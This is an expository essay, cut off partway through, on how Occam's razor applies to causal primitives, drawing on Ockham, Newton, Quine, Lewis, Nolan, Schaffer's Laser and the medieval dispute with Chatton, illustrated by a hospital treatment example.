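# Occam's razor and causal primitives: when an added causal concept is an unnecessary assumption

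## The razor and the idea of a causal primitive

Occam's razor is the principle that one should not posit more entities, kinds or basic concepts than one needs. Philosophers of causation disagree about how it applies to causal primitives, which are causal relations, laws, powers or chances that a theory does not explain in terms of anything else. Some think such primitives are clearly unnecessary and should be cut, while others reply that no account of the world is complete without one.

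Doctors give a treatment to a large number of patients, and three in four recover. Ada reports only the pattern of who took the treatment and who got better. Ben accepts Ada's report and adds a law of nature that gives anyone who takes the treatment a three-in-four chance of recovery. Cora accepts both and adds that a basic relation of causation held between the dose and the recovery, one that can't be reduced to the pattern and the law together. All three would fill in the hospital's records in the same way. The disagreement is over which of these additions, if any, is an unnecessary assumption.

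### Where the razor comes from

William of Ockham (c. 1287–1347), the English Franciscan for whom the razor is named, wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". He was not the first to think so, as the philosopher Elliott Sober points out in *Ockham's Razor* (2026); many medieval writers held a similar principle, influenced by Aristotle's dictum that nature does nothing in vain. The more familiar wording, that one must not multiply entities beyond necessity, appears nowhere in Ockham's texts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham*. It goes back to John Punch, a seventeenth-century Irish Franciscan, who called it a common axiom and did not credit Ockham with it. In his own fullest version of the principle, Ockham accepted a posit only if self-evident reasoning, experience or Scripture supported it. He therefore declined to treat relations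 as things in their own right, except in a few theological cases.

Neither of these wordings mentions causes, but a later one by the Scottish philosopher William Hamilton does. As quoted in Philosophy Now's *Parsimony*, it prohibits "the multiplication of entities, powers, principles or causes" without a proven necessity. Isaac Newton had already written a rule about causes alone. He opened the third book of *The Mathematical Principles* (1687) with a short set of principles. Under the first, natural philosophers should admit only causes that are "both true and sufficient to explain their appearances". This principle was called "Hypothesis I" in the first edition and became a rule in the second, as Ducheyne records in *An editorial history of Newton's regulae philosophandi*. Biener, in *Newton's Regulae Philosophandi*, calls the rules "maxims of causal reasoning and induction" and says they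 reflect a belief that God made nature simple and orderly.

Newton applied the rule to the moon. He took the moon to be sixty earth-radii away and calculated that, if it lost its forward motion, the force holding it in orbit would make it fall about fifteen Paris feet in one minute. That force weakens with the square of the distance, so at the earth's surface it would be 60 × 60 times stronger, and a body there would fall the same fifteen feet in one second. Stones do fall about fifteen Paris feet in their first second. From this rule and his second, which is to assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible, Newton concluded that the force on the moon is ordinary gravity.

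His second argument does not depend on simplicity. If gravity and the moon's force were different, both would act on a falling stone, and it would drop about thirty feet in its first second, which is "altogether against experience". Newton could check this by measuring how far stones fall. (An opponent might have said that the moon's force acts on the moon alone, and then Newton would have had only the rules to argue against it.) Adding Cora's relation has no similar effect that anyone could check, because three patients in four recover with or without it.

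### Silence and denial

Declining to posit something is different from denying that it exists. Sober turns this difference into two principles, which Velasco (2018) quotes in a review of *Ockham's Razors*. Both apply when the evidence does not discriminate between "X exists" and "X does not exist". Someone following the razor of silence then suspends judgment, while someone following the razor of denial denies that X exists. The two principles parallel agnosticism and atheism, and nobody can follow both in the same case. Steel's review of the book, also titled *Ockham's Razors*, contrasts being agnostic about causes that are not needed to explain the phenomena with inferring that such causes do not exist.

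John Stuart Mill supplied a version of the razor of silence. On Sober's account, Mill thought it pointless to explain an event by saying that A and B are both true when A suffices. The explanation that mentions only A leaves open whether B is true. Mill was not comparing "A and B" with "A and not B", so his remark does not support denying B. The behaviorist B. F. Skinner likewise thought that claims about the inner states of organisms could not alter the relation between stimulus and response, so he left them out without denying that such states exist.

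The chemist Antoine Lavoisier made a bolder claim about phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. He argued that if chemistry can explain everything satisfactorily without phlogiston, it is "infinitely likely that the principle does not exist". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* quotes this passage and also distinguishes the razor as a rule about what to believe from the razor as a rule about which theory to adopt for working purposes. A hospital statistician who leaves Cora's relation out of her model because it makes no difference to the calculations is following the working rule, and she doesn't need an opinion about whether the relation exists.

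Ada's report is ambiguous in this way. She may mean only that the records give her no reason to mention a basic relation of causing, in which case Cora could still be right. If she means that there is no such relation, she needs the razor of denial or a separate argument. The difference matters because the main philosophical opponents of causal primitives deny that causation is basic.

### Causes, laws and chances

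A primitive is something a theory takes as basic. It can be either an undefined concept or a feature of the world that rests on nothing else. Cora's claim is about the second kind.

In *Causation and Laws of Nature*, Schaffer gives examples of causation rather than a definition: one billiard ball strikes another, a person lifts a suitcase, a spring uncoils. A rough test is whether the effect would have occurred without the cause. Laws of nature, such as Newton's laws of motion, are what scientists' equations express, and they encode how the world develops through time. A power is a capacity to bring something about. A match has the power to light when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Schaffer uses "history" to mean the total pattern of events across space and time, including the future. A description of history in this sense contains no causal words.

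In Ada's report, "three in four" is a frequency, a count of actual patients, but in Ben's law it is a chance, a probability that belongs to each patient's situation and does not merely reflect someone's ignorance. In a small ward, the frequency can quite easily differ from the chance. If each of four patients has a 3/4 chance of recovery, independently of the others, the probability that exactly three recover is 4 × (3/4)³ × (1/4), or about 0.42, and the probability that all four recover is (3/4)⁴, or about 0.32.

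Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws, fixes every later state. If it is true, each patient's outcome was fixed in advance. Perhaps three in four patients carry an enzyme that guarantees recovery after treatment, and the doctors speak of odds only because they cannot see who has it. An unobserved factor of this sort is called a hidden variable. If determinism is false, the treatment may still cure people through indeterministic causation, in which a cause brings about its effect even though the cause and the laws allowed for the effect not to occur. Ben's law, taken at face value, describes indeterministic causation. The hospital's count fits Ben's law and the enzyme explanation equally well.

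### Reductionism, primitivism and eliminativism

Reductionism about causation is the view that causal facts consist entirely in history, or in history together with the laws. Schaffer defends the more ambitious version, on which the laws reduce to history too. He compares the world to a movie, which is complete once the director has arranged the frames. Similarly, God would need only to create spacetime and fill it with intrinsic features (those that concern how a thing is in itself) to make a world with causes and laws. The view implies that history explains the causal facts, and that two possible worlds with the same history cannot differ in their causes (that causation supervenes on history). A clear failure of either claim would refute the view.

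Ben can hold the less ambitious version. He takes his law as basic and says that the law and the pattern together are enough for the treatment to have caused a recovery. Schaffer keeps this position as a fallback and thinks it is the easier of the two to defend, because laws have a more secure place in science than causation does.

Primitivism about causation is the view that at least some causal facts are basic and do not reduce to history and laws. In Schaffer's image, the primitivist thinks that a spacetime full of intrinsic features "still needs sewing together". Cora is a primitivist in this sense. Schaffer uses the label more broadly, and it would also cover Ben, because Ben's law does not reduce to history. The distinction matters because, even if an argument showed that Ben's law is indispensable, Cora would still have to show that some causal facts do not reduce to history and laws.

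Eliminativists deny that there is any causation, or that there are any laws, in the world. Schaffer cites Bertrand Russell as an eliminativist about causation and Bas van Fraassen as one about laws. But van Fraassen's stated aim was to let the philosophy of science flourish "in the absence of laws or belief therein", and "or belief therein" also covers someone who takes no position on whether there are laws. Ada could be an eliminativist, or she could be a reductionist and say that the treatment really does cause recoveries, and that its doing so consists in a large pattern of who takes what and who gets better. Reductionism need not assume more than eliminativism, because the reductionist's causes are nothing over and above a history that the eliminativist also accepts. The eliminativist also still has to explain what doctors are getting right when they say that the treatment works.

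### Prior probability and likelihood

Arguments from the razor often depend on how probable a theory is, and it is easy to confuse a theory's prior probability with its likelihood. Suppose a pharmacist has a hundred unlabelled vials, of which ten hold a drug and ninety hold salt water. She picks one at random and a patient takes it. The prior probability that the vial held the drug, before anyone looks at the patient, is 0.1. Three in four patients recover on the drug and one in four on salt water. This patient recovers. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, so the likelihood of "drug" is 0.75 and that of "salt water" is 0.25.

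The recovery therefore favours the drug by three to one. To find out how probable the drug now is, one multiplies each likelihood by its prior:

- drug: 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075
- salt water: 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225

The drug accounts for 0.075 / 0.3, or one quarter, of the total. The evidence favors the drug, but the vial still probably held salt water.

Unlike the pharmacist's two hypotheses, Ben's and Cora's both give each recovery a probability of three-quarters. Their likelihoods are therefore equal, and the trial will never change their relative probabilities, however long it runs. Velasco argues that in such a case neither of Sober's razors follows automatically. If "the evidence does not discriminate" means that the likelihoods are equal, then X can have any probability from zero to one. My evidence may not distinguish one ticket in a large fair lottery from the others, but I should still believe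 that the ticket will lose, not suspend judgment. There is very probably an ant within a hundred feet of Velasco's front door, though he has no evidence about that spot today that would distinguish its presence from its absence. Even a hypothesis with a high likelihood may be improbable. Gremlins bowling in the attic would make a rumbling overhead very probable, but it is still reasonable to believe that there are no gremlins. Someone who thinks Cora's relation is more like the ant than the gremlins will ask what justifies giving it a low prior.

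Omitting a posit also differs from denying it because omission never makes a theory less probable, whereas denial may. Cora's theory consists of Ben's law and a further claim, so it cannot be more probable than the law alone. If the law has a probability of 0.8, and Cora's relation has a probability of 0.75 given the law, then the law and the relation together have a probability of 0.6. The law and the denial of the relation together have a probability of only 0.2.

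### Definable, basic, believable

Three questions about causation are whether we can define the concept, whether causation itself is basic, and whether we have reason to believe it exists. People often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Philosophers have long tried to complete the sentence "c causes e if and only if …" without using a causal word, and their attempts have run into counterexamples. Concluding from this that causation is basic requires another premise, which Schaffer finds in Michael Tooley. Tooley, a defender of basic causation, held that if causal facts supervened on non-causal facts, it would have to be possible in principle to analyse causal concepts in non-causal terms. Schaffer rejects this premise because attempts to analyse natural concepts virtually always fail, and nobody concludes that marching bands and motor homes are irreducible elements of reality.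 An analysis may fail because the concept is not explicit enough, because intuitions about cases mislead, or because the definition would have to be infinitely long. The special centrality of causation to human thought doesn't show that it is basic either. One can imagine a creature wired to think of everything as edible or inedible, and that would be a fact about the creature rather than about what is basic. Nor would a successful definition by itself show that the thing it defines is derivative.

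A good trial, with untreated patients for comparison, can give excellent reason to believe that the treatment causes recovery. Ben and Cora will both accept the result, and so will Ada if she is a reductionist. But none of them has learned from it that causing is basic, because the trial would have come out the same way if causing were nothing more than pattern and law. A basic relation could also exist without anyone ever having reason to believe in it, which is why the razor of denial needs more defence than the razor of silence. To meet the razor, Cora has to find something that the pattern and the law leave out, since neither the trial nor the failure of every definition of "cause" is enough.

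## What the razor counts: things, kinds, concepts or only what is fundamental

Applying Occam's razor requires a way of counting what a theory posits. If three thousand patients recover, Cora may have added three thousand instances of causing to Ben's theory, or one new kind of relation, or only one undefined word, "causes". Philosophers have defended each of these ways of counting, and some now hold that only what a theory treats as fundamental counts against it. The choice changes how theories of causation rank in simplicity.

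### Things and concepts

The American philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished a theory's ontology, the things and kinds of things that exist according to it, from its ideology, the undefined concepts needed to state it. (The word "ideology" has no political meaning here.) To find the ontology, one writes the theory in formal logic and sees what its phrases of the form "there is an x" must range over if the theory is true. For example, anyone who accepts "there is an x such that x is a neutrino" accepts that neutrinos exist. Defined concepts do not add to a theory's ideology. If a theory already has "parent" and "male", adding "father" leaves its ideology unchanged, because "father" can be defined as "male parent".

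Quine regarded a theory's ideology as a psychological matter, concerning which ideas its users have in their heads. Cowling (2013), in *Ideological parsimony*, follows David Lewis and Theodore Sider in treating it as objective. He imagines two philosophers who agree about every object that exists. One believes that some truths about what is possible or necessary do not reduce to anything else, and the other denies this. They still disagree about what the world is like.

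Cora could disagree with Ada in the same way. She could say only that "the dose caused the recovery" is true and that "caused" cannot be defined in other terms, without claiming that a third thing, a causing, exists alongside the dose and the recovery. Her list of things would then be the same as Ada's, and a razor that cut only things would leave her theory unchanged.

Cowling argues that such a razor would also have absurd results elsewhere, because a philosopher can nearly always avoid a thing by adding a concept. Instead of "there are chairs", she can say "it is chairing", as people say "it is raining", and leave the new verb undefined. If only things counted against a theory, the best theory would contain no things at all and a huge number of these verbs. Cowling concludes that things and concepts must both count, and that in principle neither counts for more than the other.

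### Individuals and kinds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity* distinguishes counting things from counting kinds with the example of a damaged lawn. Twelve rabbits could have done the damage, or one deer and three rabbits. The first hypothesis involves more animals but fewer kinds of animal.

Lewis counted only kinds. He recognised "no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony", a claim that *Quantitative Parsimony* (Nolan, 1997) sets out to answer. Lewis's view suited his acceptance of set theory, which contains a vast infinity of sets. He accepted it because it lets mathematicians get by with very few undefined concepts. If all sets belong to one kind, then by his standard believing in so many of them is no less parsimonious than believing in a few.

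Nolan's main case against Lewis comes from physics. In beta decay, an atomic nucleus emits an electron. In the 1920s and 1930s, physicists found that the nucleus lost more energy than the electron carried away. Half a unit of spin was also missing, although their laws required spin to stay constant. Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an undetected neutral particle carried off the missing energy and spin, and Enrico Fermi developed a theory of this particle, which he called the neutrino.

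One neutrino per decay is enough, but so is any other number. Baker writes out the series of rival hypotheses, on which each decay produces n neutrinos, each with a spin of 1/(2n). If E is the missing energy, each neutrino can carry E/n of it:

- one neutrino: spin 1/2, energy E
- two neutrinos: spin 1/4 each, energy E/2 each
- seventeen million neutrinos: spin 1/34,000,000 each, energy E/17,000,000 each

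If each decay emits n neutrinos, each with spin 1/(2n) and energy E/n, the total spin is always 1/2 and the total energy is always E. Physicists now believe that nothing has a spin of 1/4 or any of the smaller values, but according to Nolan they had no reason to think so at the time. Each hypothesis adds one new kind of particle, so Lewis's count of kinds gives no reason to prefer one. Yet Pauli and Fermi usually wrote as if there was one neutrino per decay. If the number of neutrinos made no difference to how good the theory was, they should have suspended judgment about it, and Nolan finds it hard to believe that they made a mistake by not doing so.

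A defender of Lewis might say that a neutrino with a quarter-unit of spin is a different kind of particle, so the theories do differ in their kinds. Nolan answers that each theory still has one new kind. The extra neutrinos also do explanatory work, since on the seventeen-million hypothesis, removing a single neutrino would leave a little energy unaccounted for. A rule against posits that explain nothing would therefore allow all seventeen million, which is why Nolan thinks that counting individuals needs its own principle. Baker argues instead that if neutrinos carry a quarter-unit of spin, one might expect some decays to release only one of them, which nobody has observed. The two-neutrino theory then needs a further law to keep the particles together, and it is worse than the one-neutrino theory because it has more to explain.

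Nolan finds the same pattern in chemistry. Two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two volumes of steam. Amedeo Avogadro assumed that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules, so each oxygen molecule had to split between two molecules of steam. Two atoms per molecule are enough (2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O), but four would give the same volumes (2H₄ + O₄ → 2H₄O₂). Avogadro chose the smallest number that fitted. André-Marie Ampère later proposed four on geometrical grounds, so a chemist could depart from the minimum if he thought he had a reason to. Nolan concedes that two episodes, and scientists' habits in general, are limited evidence about how people ought to reason.

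Nolan also thinks we should count individuals kind by kind. Otherwise, someone who believes in infinitely many numbers would have no reason to care how many neutrinos there are, because the total would be infinite either way. For causation, this means that Cora's theory is no worse because her world contains many recoveries. But suppose a rival said that each recovery involved seventeen million small causings where Cora has one. Lewis's count would rate the two theories equally, while Nolan's would favor Cora's.

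### Kinds of concept

Cowling draws the same distinction for ideology, which makes four measures: the number of things, kinds of thing, undefined concepts and kinds of undefined concept. He thinks the number of kinds of concept matters, but not the number of concepts.

His reason is that counting concepts forces arbitrary choices. "Necessarily" means "not possibly not", and "possibly" means "not necessarily not", so a theory needs only one of them as an undefined concept. The same is true of "part" and "overlaps". Someone who wants the fewest concepts must pick one from each pair, and nothing seems to favor either. If the members of a pair belong to the same kind, a theory can keep both without adding a kind.

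Counting kinds of concept rather than individual concepts can change how theories rank, as Cowling shows with three views about time. Presentists believe that only present things exist, and they need two undefined phrases, "it was the case that" and "it will be the case that". Eternalists believe that past and future things exist too, and they need neither phrase. Growing-block theorists believe in past and present things but not future ones, so they need only the second phrase. If we count individual concepts, the growing-block view has half the ideology of presentism and half the extra ontology of eternalism. If we count kinds of concept, its one phrase counts as much as the presentist's two, and it still adds past things to the ontology. Cowling thinks this explains why so many philosophers find the growing-block view inferior to both its rivals.

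He has no general account of what makes two concepts the same in kind. Being able to define each through the other is one sign, but he expects philosophers to settle the matter case by case. This leaves open whether "law", "cause", "chance" and "power", which are at least close in subject, form a single kind. If they do, Ben's theory already has a concept of that kind in "law", and adding "causes" does not make Cora's theory less parsimonious.

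Ben's own savings would also shrink on this measure. Lewis claimed to have removed an undefined notion of possibility by defining it in terms of concrete possible worlds. Cowling replies that the notion of a thing's essence is of the same kind and can't be defined that way, so Lewis still needs an undefined notion of that kind. Similarly, someone who reduces causation to laws saves nothing on this measure unless they reduce the laws too. Ben can answer that "law" and "cause" are different kinds of concept. Cowling's own test gives him some support, since Cora insists that "causes" cannot be defined through "law".

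Rubio, in *Ideological Innocence*, rejects both ways of counting concepts as guides to the truth. He compares a theory of parts and wholes whose only undefined concept is "part" with another that leaves both "part" and "overlaps" undefined and adds the usual statement linking them. With that statement in place, each theory follows from the other, and logically equivalent theories are equally probable. The theory with fewer concepts is therefore no more likely to be true. In Rubio's view, extra concepts are harmless whenever they do not increase what the theory can express. Cora cannot use this defense, because she thinks that "causes" expresses something that Ben's vocabulary leaves out. But this does not show that her extra concept is harmful, because Rubio's rule is only a test for harmless ones.

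### One cut or two

The philosopher Peter Finocchiaro argues that removing a kind of thing from a theory often means removing a concept too. On Quine's test, people accept a kind of thing when they accept a sentence of the form "there is an x, and x is F", where "F" is the predicate for that kind. To get rid of the kind, they have to stop using "F" in such sentences. In a theory of what is fundamental, "F" will be one of the undefined predicates, so cutting the kind means cutting an undefined concept.

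Finocchiaro's example is the view that only the simplest particles exist and there are no composite objects, such as tables. People who hold this view cannot accept "some composite objects are larger than others" as it stands. They replace the predicate "composite" with "arranged composite-object-wise", which applies to particles collectively rather than individually. They also need to say "there are some things" where other people say "there is a thing".

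The argument is awkward for anyone who wants fewer kinds of thing but sees no value in having fewer undefined concepts, a popular combination among metaphysicians. They have to say that dropping "composite" is a gain when described as removing a kind but not when described as removing a concept, although the deletion is the same. Finocchiaro considers giving up Quine's test and saying that a theory's ontology is whatever makes its sentences true, in which case a true sentence about composite objects might need only particles. He prefers to accept that the number of undefined concepts matters. This means he has to choose between "part" and "overlaps", and he admits that he doesn't know how.

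The dependence runs in only one direction, since someone who defines "possibly" through "necessarily" removes a concept without removing any kind of thing. Removing a kind also need not reduce the total number of concepts, because the particle theorist replaces the old predicate with new phrases that may well be more complicated. Finocchiaro's argument does establish that critics should be careful not to count the same addition against Cora twice. If she says that there are causings, she introduces a kind of thing and a predicate for it together, so her critics cannot present removing the kind and removing the predicate as two independent reasons for preferring a theory without causings.

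### Charging only for what is fundamental

All four measures leave open whether things that exist only because other things do should count against a theory. Schaffer thinks they should not. In *What Not to Multiply Without Necessity* (2015), he proposed replacing the Razor with a principle he calls the Laser, which forbids multiplying *fundamental* entities without necessity. A fundamental entity depends on nothing else, while a derivative one exists because of others, as a table exists because of its particles. The Razor already rules out needless fundamental entities, as Baron and Tallant point out in *Do not revise Ockham's razor without necessity*, so the new part of the proposal is that derivative entities do not count against a theory at all. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra, in *The Razor and the Laser*, describe this as a distinction between a theory's commitments and its costs, so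 that someone who accepts the table is committed to it, but the table does not count against their theory.

Schaffer's best-known example concerns two imaginary physicists. Esther has a successful theory with 100 types of fundamental particle. Feng then discovers 10 types of fundamental string, which combine to make up all of Esther's particles. His theory is plainly an improvement, but it is worse by the Razor because it adds the strings to her particles, for a total of 110 types of entity. It is better by the Laser, which counts only fundamental types, because it has 10 and hers has 100.

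Baron and Tallant reply that Feng's theory is also deeper and more unified, so a user of the Razor can prefer it on balance while still counting the strings against it. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra add that Feng's theory explains everything Esther's does and more. Baron and Tallant also offer an example that favors the Razor. Charlie's theory has 10 types of string that make up 100 types of particle, and Zibeon finds that the same strings can explain as much by making up only 20 types. Zibeon's theory seems better, but the two are equal by the Laser's standard. Schaffer could say that Zibeon's theory is more unified, but then his opponents can say the same about Feng's.

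Simon Thunder, who also defends the Razor, thinks that these replies leave part of Schaffer's intuition unanswered. Schaffer claimed that Feng's strings do not violate economy at all, so pointing to advantages that outweigh a violation does not answer him. Thunder suggests instead that readers assume the strings exist because Schaffer tells the story as one of discovery. If the strings do exist, it was necessary to posit them, and positing them does not violate the Razor. Without that assumption, the example compares a theory with 100 fundamental types to one with 10 fundamental and 100 derivative types, and Thunder expects people to judge it by the principle they already favor. His reply is more convincing than the others because it explains the intuition.

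Schaffer also argues from an analogy with definitions. Georg states set theory with 10 undefined concepts and defines 40 more. Hamsa manages with one and defines 99. Nobody would complain that Hamsa has 100 concepts to Georg's 50, and Schaffer infers that derivative entities should be free as well. Thunder accepts the point about concepts and rejects the inference. One can replace a defined word with its definition everywhere, and the theory will still mean the same. But if one removes the tables from a theory of particles and tables, the result is a different theory, which someone who denies that there are tables could accept. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra locate the difference elsewhere. Having few undefined concepts makes a theory easier to understand, and having few entities does not, so there is no reason to expect the two sorts of economy to work alike. (Simmering is to tomato soup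 what grilling is to steak, they remark, but only the steak changes color.)

Schaffer's last argument is that a good theory gets as much as possible out of as little as possible, so having many derivative entities is a merit, especially if they are useful. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra imagine a physicist, Dave, who adds another 200 particles to Feng's theory. The particles are derivative, since Feng's strings account for them, but they explain nothing new. Dave seems to have made the theory worse, yet it is no worse by the Laser, which counts only fundamental entities. If Schaffer answers that only useful derivative entities are a merit, he is close to agreeing with the Razor, which already permits useful ones.

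Baron and Tallant cite evidence from the history of science. Atoms are not fundamental on any metaphysical theory they know of, yet the number of atoms in a molecule mattered to the choice of Avogadro's hypothesis. In the 1950s, biologists wanted to explain why regions separated by natural barriers usually have different species, and why there are exceptions such as Madeira, which shares 40 percent of its native species with North Africa although 400 miles of sea separate them. The accepted theory explained this by migration and natural selection. Léon Croizat added the movement of land masses, and his critics objected that he was inventing new kinds of entity. Tectonic plates are clearly derivative entities, so his critics were not following the Laser. The example is good evidence of how scientists reason, but weaker evidence that they reason well, because later discoveries about continental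 drift favored Croizat.

Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra nevertheless think the Laser is partly right. Suppose that one theory has one fundamental entity and four derivative ones, while another has two of each. If each fundamental entity independently has a probability of 0.6, and the derivative ones make no further difference, the first theory has a probability of 0.6 and the second has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The first theory is more probable even though it has more entities in total. But this result depends on the theories having different fundamental entities, so it does not help Dave, whose theory has the same strings as Feng's plus 200 superfluous particles.

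The philosopher Karen Bennett defends the Laser with an argument from probability. If the fundamental facts F necessitate the derivative facts N, then N holds whenever F does, so F and N together are exactly as probable as F alone. Adding N therefore appears not to make a theory any worse. On Schaffer's view, history necessitates the causal facts, so history with causes would be exactly as probable as history by itself.

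Thunder accepts the equation but notes that it does not fix the value of either side. A believer in the Razor who gave F a probability of 0.7 and then learned that F necessitates N could lower both sides to 0.6. This is harder to accept when F is history. Ada has the hospital's records in front of her, and it would be odd for her to become less sure who recovered because someone persuaded her that recoveries necessitate causings. It makes more sense for her to doubt that history necessitates the causal facts, which is what reductionists and primitivists already disagreed about.

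### Four theories of causation, counted

A reductionist holds that causings are derivative, so the Laser does not count them against her theory. The Razor does, unless she says that each causing is identical to some part of history, in which case she has already listed the causings by listing history. The phrase "nothing over and above history" can mean either that causings are identical to parts of history or that they are distinct from history but derive from it. The difference affects how her theory compares with that of an eliminativist, who says that there are no causings. The two theories are equally economical if causings are parts of history, or if the Laser is correct. If causings are derivative but distinct from history, and the Razor is correct, the eliminativist's theory is more economical.

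A small ward makes it possible to count exactly. Four patients each take a dose, and three recover. Four theories accept this history and add the following:

- **History alone, with laws as summaries.** The law summarizes who took a dose and who recovered, and the three causings consist in the same pattern. The law and the causings are all derivative, and the theory needs no new undefined concept.
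- **History plus a primitive law.** This is Ben's theory. The law is fundamental, and the law and the pattern together give rise to three derivative causings. The new undefined concept is "it is a law that".
- **History plus a primitive causal relation.** Each recovery involves one fundamental causing, and the law only summarizes the causings. The new undefined concept is "causes".
- **Basic powers.** Every dose has a fundamental power to cure, including the one that failed. The three causings are exercises of these powers, and the law summarizes how the powers behave, so the causings and the law are derivative. The new undefined concept is "has the power to".

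The figures depend on the assumptions that laws, causings and powers are things one can count, and that derivative things are distinct from what they derive from.

| Theory | Things added | Kinds of thing added | Undefined concepts added | Kinds of concept added | Charged under the Laser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History alone, laws as summaries | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| History plus a primitive law | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 law |
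| History plus a primitive causal relation | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 causings |
| Basic powers | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 powers |

When the Razor counts things or kinds of thing, the top three theories tie. Their defenders all believe in one law and three causings and disagree only about which of these are basic, which does not affect the count. Cora takes both the law and the causal relation as fundamental, so she too has four things of two kinds and ties with them. This is surprising because reductionism has a reputation for economy. On these assumptions, its advantage in ontology comes entirely from the Laser, which counts four things for Cora, one for Ben and none for the reductionist.

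A reductionist who rejects the Laser can get the same advantage by identifying derivative things with what they derive from. If all four theories do this, the derivative entries disappear, and the figures for things added become 0, 1, 3 and 4. The reductionist also does better on concepts whichever principle is correct, because she is the only one who adds no undefined concept. Cora adds two, "law" and "causes", which may or may not be of the same kind. If they are, she adds as many kinds of concept as Ben but more concepts.

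The size of the hospital matters only to someone who counts individuals. With 4,000 doses and 3,000 recoveries, Ben's theory still has one fundamental law, while the theory with a causal relation now needs 3,000 fundamental causings and the powers theory needs 4,000 powers. Someone who applies the Laser to kinds, as Lewis would, finds one new fundamental kind in each theory and so counts them as equal. Nolan's reply about the different kinds of neutrino suggests that he would allow a comparison of one law with 3,000 causings. But the neutrino theories differed in little besides the number and size of their particles, and a law is a very different sort of thing from a causing, so his examples give less support to this comparison.

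Ben could also refuse to count his law as a thing. He could say "it is a law that three in four recover" and treat "it is a law that" as an undefined phrase that refers to nothing. By the Laser's count, he would then add no things, and he would differ from the reductionist only in the two columns for concepts. Someone who believes in a causal relation can treat "causes" the same way. Whether this makes either view simpler overall depends on Cowling's claim that concepts matter as much as things.

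The entry for basic powers assumes that a dose has some ordinary chemical nature and also a power. A believer in powers may say instead that being a dose of this drug just is having the power to cure. The four powers then replace four features that the other theories already include in history, and "has the power to" replaces "dose" as an undefined term, since "dose" can now be defined. The powers theory then ties with history alone on things, on kinds of thing, on the number of undefined concepts and under the Laser. It does worse only on kinds of concept, because it still needs non-causal words to describe the recoveries.

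A believer in basic laws may be able to make a similar exchange. Allori (2025), in *A minimal metaphysics of thin-objects and nomic structure*, holds that all fundamental objects are identical, and that sorting them into electrons and protons by charge, mass and spin is artificial. She combines these objects with "nomic structure" (structure that has to do with laws). If laws can explain what physicists usually explain by charge and mass, then accepting a basic law adds one fundamental kind and may remove several. The resulting theory could have fewer fundamental kinds than a reductionist theory that has no basic laws but many sorts of particle.

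## When a causal posit counts as necessary

The razor prohibits only unnecessary posits, so Cora can admit that her causal relation is an extra one, however we count, and still keep it if she can show she needs it. To decide whether she does, we need a test for when a theory posits too little. William of Ockham and his younger colleague Walter Chatton, both Franciscans at Oxford in the early fourteenth century, disagreed about what the test should be, and causation was one of their main examples.

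### Ockham's three things

Medieval philosophers usually described causation in terms of things rather than events, as Pasnau explains in *Who killed the causality of things?* In their terms, when a fire heats a pot of water, the fire is the agent, the water is the patient, and the heat in the water is the effect. Some added a fourth item, the fire's action of heating.

In a passage that Brower-Toland (2017) translates in *Causation and Mental Content*, Ockham argued that one need not posit a fourth thing when three suffice to make a statement true. For him, "The fire is acting on the water" is true because there is a fire, there is water, and there is heat in the water that would not naturally have arisen if the fire had been absent. The fire's action is just this heat, described as coming from the fire. The fire must also be close to the water, but Ockham did not regard closeness as a thing.

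Ockham accepted that fires heat water. He held that causation is real even though it is not a thing distinct from the cause and the effect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Causality*. In this respect he resembles a reductionist more than an eliminativist. Historians long read him as an early David Hume, for whom causation was only regular succession, but scholars have since abandoned this reading, according to Toth's *Ockham on Divine Concurrence*. Ockham also believed that people can discover causes by experience. If someone with a fever eats a herb and recovers, and an observer can rule out every other cause, the observer knows that the herb cured the fever and can infer that other herbs of the same kind cure fevers too.

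His clause about what would have happened without the fire is important. Gabriel Biel, a later theologian who followed Ockham, explains why in *Whether the sacraments of the New Covenant are effective causes of grace*. If a cause were just a thing whose existence is followed by another's, two children conceived at the same moment by different mothers would be causes of each other. Biel therefore adds that without the cause, the effect would not have existed in the way it did. He also warns against imagining "some middle thing" between the fire and the heat.

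Biel explains why the heat would be missing without the fire by saying that God has decided to produce heat regularly when fire is present and not when it is absent. He compares this to a king who decrees that anyone presenting a certain lead coin will receive 100 florins. Nothing in the lead produces the money, and Biel finds it plausible that fire, too, produces heat only because God has willed it. His account adds no fourth thing to the kitchen, but it does include a standing decree, which plays the same role as the basic law in Ben's theory.

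Peter Auriol, another Franciscan, raised a different difficulty. Suppose that two fires are equally close to some water and only one of them heats it. The fires, the water and the heat do not seem to settle which one did. Ockham discussed a similar case and said that, because of an effect's own nature, only one particular cause can naturally produce each natural effect. This avoids adding another thing by building a fact about the heat's origin into the heat. A modern reductionist could not give this answer, because history, as she understands it, contains no causal features.

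### Chatton's anti-razor

Chatton's rule is nearly the reverse of Ockham's. If three things are not enough to make a statement true, we must posit a fourth, and if four are not enough, a fifth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Walter Chatton* (2006) points out that this is trivial by itself, because everyone agrees that we should posit as many things as we need. The controversial part is Chatton's test for when things are not enough. He said they are not enough if they could all be present, in the same arrangement and for the same length of time, with nothing added, and the statement could still be false.

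Medieval theologians believed that God could suspend a fire's action, as in the biblical story of the three men who walked unharmed in a furnace. Suppose that God does this to the fire under the pot and heats the water himself. The fire, the water and the heat are all still in the same places, but "this fire heated that water" is false, so by Chatton's test those three things are not enough to make it true. Chatton argued this way about a fire and a piece of wood. *Can God Make a Picasso?* (Keele 2007) explains that he concluded that the fire contains a further item, an active heating directed at the wood, and that the wood contains a corresponding item, a being-heated directed at the fire.

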